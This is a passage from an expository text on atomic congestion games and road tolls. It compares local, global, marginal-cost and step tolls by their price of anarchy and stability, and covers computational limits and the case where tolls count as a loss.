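An atomic congestion game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1973, has n drivers and a set of roads. Each driver has a list of possible routes, each a set of roads. When k drivers use a road, each bears a cost l(k), so the social cost is the sum of k·l(k) over all roads. As before, the toll, now written t(k), does not count towards the social cost.

At least one equilibrium always exists. For each road, we can add up the cost plus toll that a driver would face with one driver on the road, with two, and so on up to the current number. When a driver switches to a cheaper route, the total of these sums over all roads falls by exactly the amount the driver saves. Because the total falls with every switch, no assignment of drivers to routes can repeat. There are only finitely many assignments, so the switching must end at one where no driver can save by changing routes,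 which is an equilibrium.

A toll rule sets a toll function for every road in every game. Its price of anarchy is the worst ratio over a class of games, such as all those with affine costs.

### Local and global tolls

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of toll rule. A local rule sets each road's toll from that road's cost function alone. A global rule can also use the other roads' cost functions, the network's layout, and every driver's origin and destination. A toll-setter using a local rule is like the one in the taxed price of anarchy, who knows the harm but not the demand. A local rule does not need updating when drivers change their destinations or, as *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) points out, when roads or drivers are added or removed.

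The following example shows what is lost by using a local rule. It is a variant of one in Meir and Parkes (2016), *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?* There are three roads, A, B and C, and a road used by k drivers costs each of them k. Driver 1 can take A or B, driver 2 can take B or C, and driver 3 can take only C. The optimum puts one driver on each road, at a social cost of 3.

Suppose instead that driver 1 takes B and the other two take C, at a social cost of 1 + 4 = 5. A local rule gives the three roads the same toll function because they have the same cost function. Driver 1 would be alone on either A or B, and so would pay the same on both. Driver 2 would share either B or C with one other driver, and so would also pay the same on both. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium under every local toll, and no local rule can guarantee a ratio below 5/3 for affine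 costs.

A global rule can charge 0.25 on B and 0.5 on C. Driver 1 then prefers A, driver 2 moves to B, and the optimum is the only equilibrium. But these tolls are tailored to these drivers. If driver 3 could take only A instead, the same tolls would allow an equilibrium with drivers 1 and 3 on A and driver 2 on B, because drivers 1 and 2 would each be worse off switching. The social cost of this equilibrium is again 5, compared with 3 at the optimum.

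Tolls can more easily make the optimum an equilibrium than remove the other equilibria. In *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*, Fotakis and Spirakis (2008) make the optimum an equilibrium in networks where all drivers share an origin and a destination, by setting tolls that put every road in use on a cheapest route. In *Tolls For Atomic Congestion Games*, Stoll (2021) asks when tolls can make a chosen traffic pattern the only equilibrium.

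### What different tolls guarantee

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy under several toll rules when costs are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The figures for global tolls come from earlier work by other researchers.

| Toll rule | Affine costs | Quadratic costs | Cubic costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |
| No toll | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
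| Best constant local toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Best local toll | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 |
| Global toll | 2 | 5 | 15 |

All these ratios are far above the untolled values for a continuum of drivers, which are 1.33, 1.63 and 1.90. The best local toll gives a ratio only 0.6 percent higher than the best global toll for affine costs and 3.7 percent higher for cubic ones. Constant tolls also do well for polynomial costs of low degree. For example, when the cost is a·x² + b·x + c, a constant toll of 3a guarantees a ratio of at most 16/3. They fall behind varying tolls at high degrees. At degree six, the best constant toll guarantees a ratio of at most about 3,326, compared with about 968 for the best varying toll.

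### Why the marginal-cost toll can be worse than none

With finitely many drivers, the marginal-cost toll is

t(k) = (k − 1)·[l(k) − l(k − 1)],

which is the extra delay that one driver causes the other k − 1. A driver's cost plus toll on a road therefore equals the amount by which that driver's presence raises the road's total cost. Any switch that saves a driver money reduces the social cost by the same amount, so the optimum is always an equilibrium.

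Paccagnan and colleagues use a game with two drivers to show that a much worse equilibrium can exist alongside an optimal one. Every road costs each driver k when k drivers use it. Each driver has a direct route of one road and a detour of three roads, the last of which is the other driver's direct road. If both drive directly, each has a cost of 1, and the social cost is 2.

If both drivers take their detours, there is one driver on each road, so nobody pays a toll and each has a cost of 3. A driver who switched to the direct road would share it with the other driver and pay a toll of 1 on top of a cost of 2, which is also 3 in total. Taking both detours is therefore an equilibrium, with a social cost of 6. Without the toll, switching would cost only 2, so both drivers would leave their detours. The toll discourages each driver from taking the direct road because the other is on it, even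 though the other would not be on it at the optimum.

No game with affine costs has a higher ratio under this toll. For roads that cost k, the proof takes three steps. Let u be the number of drivers on a road in equilibrium, and v the number at the optimum.

1. Cost plus toll on a road with k drivers is 2k − 1. A driver who switched alone to their optimal route would pay at most 2u + 1 on each road of that route. Nobody gains by switching, so the sum of u·(2u − 1) over all roads is at most the sum of v·(2u + 1).
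2. On every road, v·(2u + 1) − u·(2u − 1) + u² is at most 3v². The difference between the two sides is (u − v)(u − v − 1) + 2v(v − 1), and a product of two consecutive whole numbers is never negative.
3. Adding up the second step over all roads and using the first shows that the sum of u² is at most three times the sum of v². These sums are the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost.

### Finding the best local toll

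The same kind of proof works for other tolls, and Paccagnan and colleagues turn the search for the best one into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let f(k) be the cost plus toll on a road with k drivers. The program chooses the values f(1), …, f(n) and a number ρ so that ρ is as large as possible and

v·l(v) − ρ·u·l(u) + u·f(u) − v·f(u + 1) ≥ 0

for all whole numbers u and v from 0 to n. (If u + v exceeds n, some drivers must use the road in both patterns, and the condition changes slightly.)

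In equilibrium, no driver gains by switching to their optimal route, so the sum of u·f(u) over all roads is at most the sum of v·f(u + 1). Summing the inequality over all roads therefore shows that the optimal cost is at least ρ times the equilibrium cost, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is at most 1/ρ. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that no local toll does better. For affine, quadratic and cubic costs, solving a program for 40 drivers is enough to find tolls that come within a tiny fraction of the best guarantee for any number of drivers.

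The toll for a sum of simple cost functions is the sum of their tolls. For a road with cost 3x² + 2x, the toll is three times the toll for x² plus twice the toll for x. The toll-setter must still know these coefficients, as Chiu and Ferguson (2025) note in *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*.

For a road with cost x, the formulas give the following values of cost plus toll, relative to what a lone driver pays:

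| Drivers on the road | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant toll (0.87) | Best local toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 2.61 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

The marginal-cost toll makes crowding more expensive for drivers, while the best local toll makes it relatively cheaper. In the two-driver game, a driver on a detour that costs 3 would switch to the direct road, which would cost 1.50.

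If a lone driver pays no toll, the scheme must subsidize two drivers who share a road by about 0.50 each. To avoid subsidies, the authority can multiply cost plus toll on every road by the same factor, which doesn't change anyone's choice of route. With a factor of 2.012, a lone driver on this road pays a toll of 1.01, and five drivers pay 1.41 each.

### What a better worst case costs

Lowering the relative cost of crowding removes some bad equilibria, but it can also remove good ones. Suppose two drivers choose between a road with cost x, where x is the number of drivers on it, and a road that always costs 1.6. The optimum is one driver on each, at a social cost of 2.6. Without a toll this is the only equilibrium, because a second driver on the first road would have a cost of 2. The best local toll puts no toll on the constant road, and a second driver on the first road then faces a cost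 of only 1.50. Both drivers take the first road because 1.50 is less than 1.6, and the social cost rises to 4.

*The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proves that, for convex, non-decreasing costs, a local toll that minimizes the price of anarchy has an equally high price of stability. For affine costs both are 2.012, so in some games even the best equilibrium costs about twice the optimum. The marginal-cost toll is the only local rule with a price of stability of 1, and its price of anarchy is 3.

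The choice between these tolls depends on how well drivers escape bad equilibria. If they occasionally make mistakes, as in Sandholm's model, the marginal-cost toll keeps them at the optimum most of the time in the long run. If they stay wherever they first settle, the best local toll has the stronger guarantee. Charging no toll is a poor compromise, at least for affine and quadratic costs, because some local tolls have both a lower price of anarchy and a lower price of stability.

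### A limit set by computation

Global tolls achieve the ratios of 2, 5 and 15 in the first table. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that an authority with limited computing time cannot guarantee lower ratios, even if it knows everything about the game and can assign every driver a route. Doing so is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size) that guaranteed lower ratios would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that most researchers believe have none.

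For roads that all have the same cost function l, the limit is the largest value over x = 1, 2, 3, … of

E[P·l(P)] / (x·l(x)),

where P is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean x, and E denotes the average. The Poisson distribution describes how many drivers end up on a road when many drivers each have a small chance of choosing it. If l(x) = x, the formula gives (x² + x)/x², which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. For x² and x³ the limits are 5 and 15. These are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups: a set of two items has 2 such divisions, a set of three has 5, and a set of four has 15.

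The proof constructs two kinds of games that are NP-hard to tell apart. In the first, drivers can coordinate so that every road carries exactly x of them. In the second, whatever routes drivers take, almost every road fills up as if they had chosen at random. An algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than the formula allows could tell the two kinds apart.

Paccagnan and Gairing also design tolls that bring the price of anarchy as close to this limit as the authority likes. They first solve an easier problem in which each driver can be split among several routes and each road's cost is its average cost under Poisson traffic. They then calculate every road's toll from the solution, and the whole calculation takes only polynomial time. So in the worst case, an authority with limited computing time can do as well by charging tolls as by dictating routes.

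The limit is much lower if a single driver adds little to the cost of a road. For costs of the form ax + b, the limit is 1 + q, where q is the largest value of a/(a + b) across all roads. If a trip along an empty road takes ten minutes and each driver adds a tenth of a minute, the limit is about 1.01. Paccagnan and Gairing find limits close to 1 for standard models of real road networks, including Sioux Falls, Anaheim and Chicago.

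This limit is computational. In an atomic network, the toll-setter may know every driver's options and still be unable to calculate the best pattern in time. Not knowing the network and its drivers adds little to the loss, since the best local toll guarantees a ratio of 2.012 instead of 2. The losses in the taxed price of anarchy, by contrast, arise only because the toll-setter does not know the demand, so more computing power would not reduce them.

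Drivers' inability to coordinate imposes another limit. Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan (2023), in *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*, consider m identical drivers who each choose one of m identical roads. The optimum is one driver per road. But any toll that treats identical drivers identically leaves an equilibrium in which all drivers choose at random with the same probabilities. If a road takes k minutes when k drivers use it, the average total travel time in that equilibrium is at least 2 − 1/m times the optimum. This ratio is 1.9 for ten drivers and approaches 2 as m grows, however much computing the authority can do. Without a toll, drivers who happened to find separate roads would stay there, because sharing a road would double their travel time. The random equilibrium is therefore a weak prediction for people who make the same trip every day.

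### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the two-driver game, both drivers are indifferent between the detour and the direct road, so one can switch to the direct road without losing anything. The other then shares the last road of the detour and strictly prefers the direct road, so this one switch is enough to lead both drivers to the optimum.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that this indifference holds in every game that reaches the highest possible ratio, whether there is no toll or any local toll that, like those above, adds up across simple cost functions. At the worst equilibrium of such a game, each driver would face exactly the same cost after switching alone to their optimal route. Hill and colleagues conclude that these equilibria are probably rare, and that drivers may avoid them by choosing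 at random among routes of equal cost.

They also measure how firmly drivers prefer their equilibrium routes. The stability margin S is the total drivers would lose if each switched alone to their optimal route, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. For affine costs without tolls, an earlier bound they quote gives a ratio of at most the larger of 1 and 5/(2 + 3S). For the marginal-cost toll, including the margin in the first step of the proof above gives a bound of 3/(1 + S).

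| Stability margin S | Highest ratio without a toll | Highest ratio under the marginal-cost toll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The table shows that drivers can strictly prefer to stay in a bad equilibrium under the marginal-cost toll. In the two-driver game, suppose the two roads that only one driver can use cost 0.5 each instead of 1. Each detour then costs 2, while switching alone to the direct road would still cost 3, so both drivers prefer to stay even though their total cost is twice the optimum. Without a toll, switching would cost 2 and they would be indifferent.

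The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt the most extreme ratios, but not to dismiss ratios of 2. It also assumes that a game reaches the highest ratio exactly. If each detour had a cost of 2.9, the ratio would be 2.9 and both drivers would slightly prefer to stay. Drivers who make occasional mistakes could easily leave that equilibrium, but drivers who choose at random only among routes of equal cost never would.

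Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, that reducing learning by many players to static equilibria hides what happens while they are out of equilibrium.

### Many drivers on the same network

Meir and Parkes prove that, on a fixed network where total delay is convex on every road, every equilibrium under the marginal-cost toll comes as close to the optimum as desired once there are enough drivers. They keep total traffic constant as the number of drivers grows, so each driver makes up a smaller share of it. A driver who switches routes then barely changes the cost of the new route, so the equilibrium condition becomes nearly the same as for a continuum of drivers.

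To see this in the two-driver game, replace each driver with a group of n drivers, and let a road with k drivers cost k/n. If everyone took a detour, all three roads of each detour would carry tolls, and drivers would leave the detours. In the worst equilibrium that remains, one driver from each group takes the detour, and the ratio is 1 + 2/n².

| Drivers in each group | Worst ratio under the marginal-cost toll |
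|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.0002 |

Meir and Parkes extend the result to drivers who weigh tolls differently than the authority intends. For affine costs and a large population, the ratio is at most about 1.07 if all drivers give tolls half the intended weight, and at most about 1.13 if all give them twice the intended weight.

Adding drivers does not help if the network grows with them. A thousand separate copies of the two-driver game have 2,000 drivers, but the ratio under the marginal-cost toll can still be 3 because each road serves only two of them. The ratio depends on how much one driver can change the delay on a road. Paccagnan and Gairing note that a few vehicles can noticeably affect congestion in a city centre with low-capacity streets. The theorem also requires convex total delay, so it does not rule out bad equilibria like the one at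 the lake, which exist even with a continuum of users.

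## What if the toll itself counts as a loss?

Toll payments can be left out of the social cost only if the revenue is refunded or spent on something drivers value as much. They are a loss if refunds would be impractical or if the charge isn't money. A lower speed limit or a queue at a barrier can steer drivers as a toll does, but nobody receives the time they lose. For such cases, Cole and colleagues look for the tolls that minimise the total burden on drivers, counted as travel time plus tolls.

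On Pigou's two roads with one unit of traffic, the toll of 1/2 leaves the sum of travel time and tolls at 1, because the revenue of 1/4 equals the travel time saved. If collecting the toll wastes only a share w of the revenue, the total loss is 3/4 + w/4, so at this demand the toll is worthwhile unless it wastes all the revenue.

At lower demand, a toll that counts in full can make drivers much worse off. The table gives the burden per driver:

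| Demand | Lowest possible travel time | No toll | Toll of x | Fixed toll of 1/2 | Narrow road closed to newcomers at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Neither toll ever reduces the burden. Closing the narrow road once it carries half a unit of traffic produces the optimum at every demand without charging anyone.

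### Marginal-cost tolls and road closures

Cole and colleagues prove that marginal-cost tolls cannot reduce the burden in any network with affine costs where all drivers have the same origin and destination. They prove this by comparing two levels of demand.

1. At the optimum, a driver on a road with cost a·x + b also pays a toll of a·x, and so faces 2a·x + b in total.
2. Suppose demand were only half as large, and every road carried half of its untolled traffic. The sum 2a·(x/2) + b equals a·x + b, so every route would cost a driver exactly what it costs without tolls at full demand. This pattern is therefore an equilibrium at half demand when drivers face 2a·x + b on each road.
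3. Doubling demand cannot reduce the cost per driver. At full demand, the burden with tolls is therefore at least as high as the burden without them.

Other tolls can help, as the Braess network shows. At a demand of 1, each driver's travel time is 2 without tolls. Marginal-cost tolls of 1/2 on the two narrow roads reduce the travel time to 3/2, but every driver pays 1/2, so the burden stays at 2. A toll of 1/2 on the middle road also reduces the travel time to 3/2, and no one pays it because no one uses that road.

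That toll closes a road. Cole and colleagues prove that in affine networks with one origin and one destination, no set of tolls reduces the burden more than closing the right roads does. The burden can fall by at most a factor of 4/3, as it does in the Braess network.

With other cost functions, a toll that people do pay can achieve more. A small case of a construction by Cole and colleagues uses the Braess layout with a demand of 2. Each narrow road takes no time until it carries 1.5 units of traffic, and its travel time then climbs to 1 at 2 units. Each wide road takes 1 up to half a unit of traffic and 2 just beyond that. Without tolls, everyone takes the shortcut and each trip takes 2. Closing the shortcut overloads the wide roads, so each trip still takes 2. A toll of 1 on the shortcut keeps half the drivers on it and moves a quarter to each of the other routes, which reduces everyone's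 burden (travel time plus toll) to 1. In networks with n junctions, tolls can reduce the burden by a factor of up to n/2 (rounded down), even where closing roads doesn't reduce it at all.

Finding the best tolls is hard even for affine costs. Charging nothing always gives a burden within a factor of 4/3 of the best, and Cole and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether two given pairs of points in a network can be connected by two routes that share no junction. They add four roads to the network so that the best tolls give a burden of 3/2 if such routes exist and at least 2 if they do not. An algorithm that guaranteed a factor below 4/3 would therefore solve the routing problem.

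### How large the burden can be

On a road with travel time a·x^p + b, the marginal-cost toll is p·a·x^p, which is at most p times the travel time. Drivers' total burden, travel time plus tolls, is therefore at most p + 1 times the lowest possible total travel time, or twice that time when travel times are affine. Christodoulou and colleagues note that Pigou's roads reach this factor of 2 at any demand up to 1/2, because all drivers then take the narrow road, as they would without a toll, and each driver's toll equals their travel time.

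Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (*The Efficiency of Optimal Taxes*, 2004) proved that the burden of tolls is bounded relative to the social optimum for large classes of cost functions. They also found that when the social cost includes tolls, the price of anarchy for some cost functions is lower than without tolls. Wang, Yeh and Chen (*An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing*, 2016) give the 2004 paper's bounds as 2 in general and 5/4 for affine costs.

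The 5/4 ratio cannot be relative to travel time alone. On Pigou's roads at a demand of 1, any fixed tolls that split drivers evenly leave a burden of at least 1, which is 4/3 of the lowest possible travel time. The optimum in the comparison presumably includes tolls too, so a ratio of 5/4 instead of 4/3 does not mean that drivers are better off. By the theorem of Cole and colleagues, marginal-cost tolls never make drivers better off in affine networks with one origin and one destination.

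### Raising delays without knowing demand

In the engineered price of anarchy of Christodoulou and colleagues, the designer may raise the cost function of any road but never lower it, and an adversary then picks the demand r. The measure is

ePoA = max over r of Ĉ(r) / C*(r),

where Ĉ(r) is the cost of the worst equilibrium with the raised cost functions, and C*(r) is the lowest possible cost with the original ones.

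Raising costs continuously does not help on parallel roads. If the tolls changed the traffic pattern, some road would carry more traffic than before, so its cost would be at least what every driver originally faced. All roads in use have the same raised cost in equilibrium, so every driver would then face at least that cost.

A sudden jump in cost can help because it allows roads in use to have different costs. On Pigou's roads with the closure, drivers on the narrow road have a cost of 1/2 and the others have a cost of 1, but one more driver on the narrow road would trigger the jump. Christodoulou and colleagues use an equilibrium concept in which drivers take such a jump into account when they consider switching.

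Their basic mechanism extends this idea to any two parallel roads with affine costs. Road A, which is faster when empty, has cost a₁x + b₁, and road B has cost a₂x + b₂.

1. Calculate the demand at which drivers would start to use B without any intervention, which is r₂ = (b₂ − b₁)/a₁. A planner would start to use B at half that demand.
2. If a₁ is at most four times a₂, change nothing. Drivers still start to use B too late, but the untolled ratio is at most 5/4.
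3. If a₁ is more than four times a₂, close A to further traffic once it carries r₂/2. The outcome is optimal up to that demand, and all additional drivers take B. A planner would send some of them to A, but the resulting loss is at most a quarter of the optimal cost.

The mechanism therefore guarantees 5/4 instead of 4/3. An authority could approximate the closure by limiting how many vehicles enter A per minute, with any others waiting in a growing queue.

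A permanent closure is wasteful at very high demand, when both roads should carry more traffic. The improved mechanism therefore raises the cost of A only to a finite level. Suppose A costs x and B costs 1 + x/4. The best version leaves A unchanged until it carries 0.844, then sets its cost to 1.652 until its traffic reaches 1.652, where the ordinary cost catches up. A speed limit that applies above a certain level of traffic would have this effect. The table shows the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost, with the added cost included:

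| Demand | No intervention | Cost of A raised between 0.844 and 1.652 | Step toll of 0.808 on A beyond 0.844 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.844 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.46 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

Drivers start to use B at a demand of 0.844 instead of 1, which removes the peak ratio of 1.25. At a demand of about 3.45, B is so slow that drivers return to A despite its raised cost, and everyone's cost jumps to the higher level. The mechanism raises the ratio there, but the worst ratio over all demands falls from 1.25 to about 1.15.

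For any two parallel affine roads, the improved mechanism guarantees a ratio of at most 1.192. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 1.191 if its raised costs never fall as traffic grows and an equilibrium exists at every demand. In their hardest example, a₁ is about 2.1 times a₂, and the ratio without tolls is only 1.204, so raising costs hardly helps. The ratio improves most on pairs like Pigou's, where B slows down very little with traffic.

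### Step-function tolls

The last column of the table uses a simpler charge from Wang and colleagues, a toll that applies once traffic passes a threshold and stays in force however much traffic grows. They prove that such tolls also guarantee at most 1.192 at every demand, with the toll counted, under these conditions:

- Two parallel roads connect one origin to one destination.
- Both roads have affine costs that never fall with traffic.
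- The toll applies only to A, and only if the untolled ratio would otherwise exceed 1.192 at some demand.
- The designer chooses the threshold, which lies between r₂/2 and r₂, and the height of the toll to suit the two cost functions.

Wang and colleagues define the threshold in terms of total traffic on both roads. Taken literally, this toll could not help, because total traffic is the same whichever road drivers choose. At any given demand the toll would be a constant charge, and the argument against continuous charges would apply. However, their cost formulas fit a toll that depends only on traffic on A, like the one in the table.

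The guarantees are weaker with more than two parallel roads. Christodoulou and colleagues order the roads by travel time when empty and look for any road that absorbs traffic much better than all the earlier ones combined. At the demand where a planner would start to use such a road, they hold traffic on the earlier roads fixed and send all further drivers to the later ones. This keeps the ratio below 4/3 for any number of roads, but the bound approaches 4/3 as the number grows.

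The bound of Wang and colleagues depends instead on how different the roads are. As demand grows, untolled drivers start to use one road after another. If the demand at which they start to use each road is at least 1 + ε times that for the previous road, with ε at most 1, step tolls guarantee a ratio below 4/3 − (1/3)·(ε/3)³. Even for ε = 1, this bound is about 1.321, only slightly below 4/3. The bound improves to 1.281 if the roads form distinct groups, such as motorways and local streets. The demands at which drivers start to use the roads must then differ by at most 5 percent within a group and at least twentyfold between groups.

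Each of these charges depends only on traffic on its own road. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, if the designer could also observe total traffic, the best ratio on parallel roads would be 1, because each road could close once it reached its optimal share. *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays* (2014) relaxes a different restriction, requiring only that a road's delay not fall on average.

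### Comparison with the taxed price of anarchy

The table sets the taxed price of anarchy beside the engineered version and the burden that Cole and colleagues minimise.

| | Taxed price of anarchy | Engineered price of anarchy | Burden in Cole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks demand? | An adversary picks any alternative-cost function after seeing the toll | An adversary picks the amount of traffic after seeing the raised costs | The designer knows the amount of traffic in advance |
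| Do tolls count? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which equilibrium? | The worst | The worst | Any, since all have the same cost |
| Which cost functions? | Any continuous, non-decreasing externality function | Affine costs on parallel roads, in the main results | Non-decreasing costs, with the strongest results for affine ones |

Tolls can be worthwhile in the game of Babaioff and colleagues even if all the revenue is wasted. Suppose l(x) = x and the toll is a constant 1. Use is then optimal, and the x users pay x in total, which is no more than the harm they cause. Social cost plus tolls is therefore at most twice the optimal social cost, whereas without a toll the ratio of social cost to its optimum has no upper limit.

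If payments count as a loss, no other toll can guarantee a ratio below 2. Let p be the toll at full use, and suppose everyone would lose exactly p by staying away. Full use is then an equilibrium with a burden of 1 + p. The optimal social cost is at most 1, the cost of full use without payments, and at most p, the cost if nobody uses the resource. The burden is therefore at least twice the optimal social cost for every p.

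The toll helps here because people who stay away pay nothing, and everyone benefits when they stop causing harm. But on Pigou's roads, drivers who switch from the narrow road to the wide one still have a travel time of 1, and those who remain pay a toll worth as much as the time they save.
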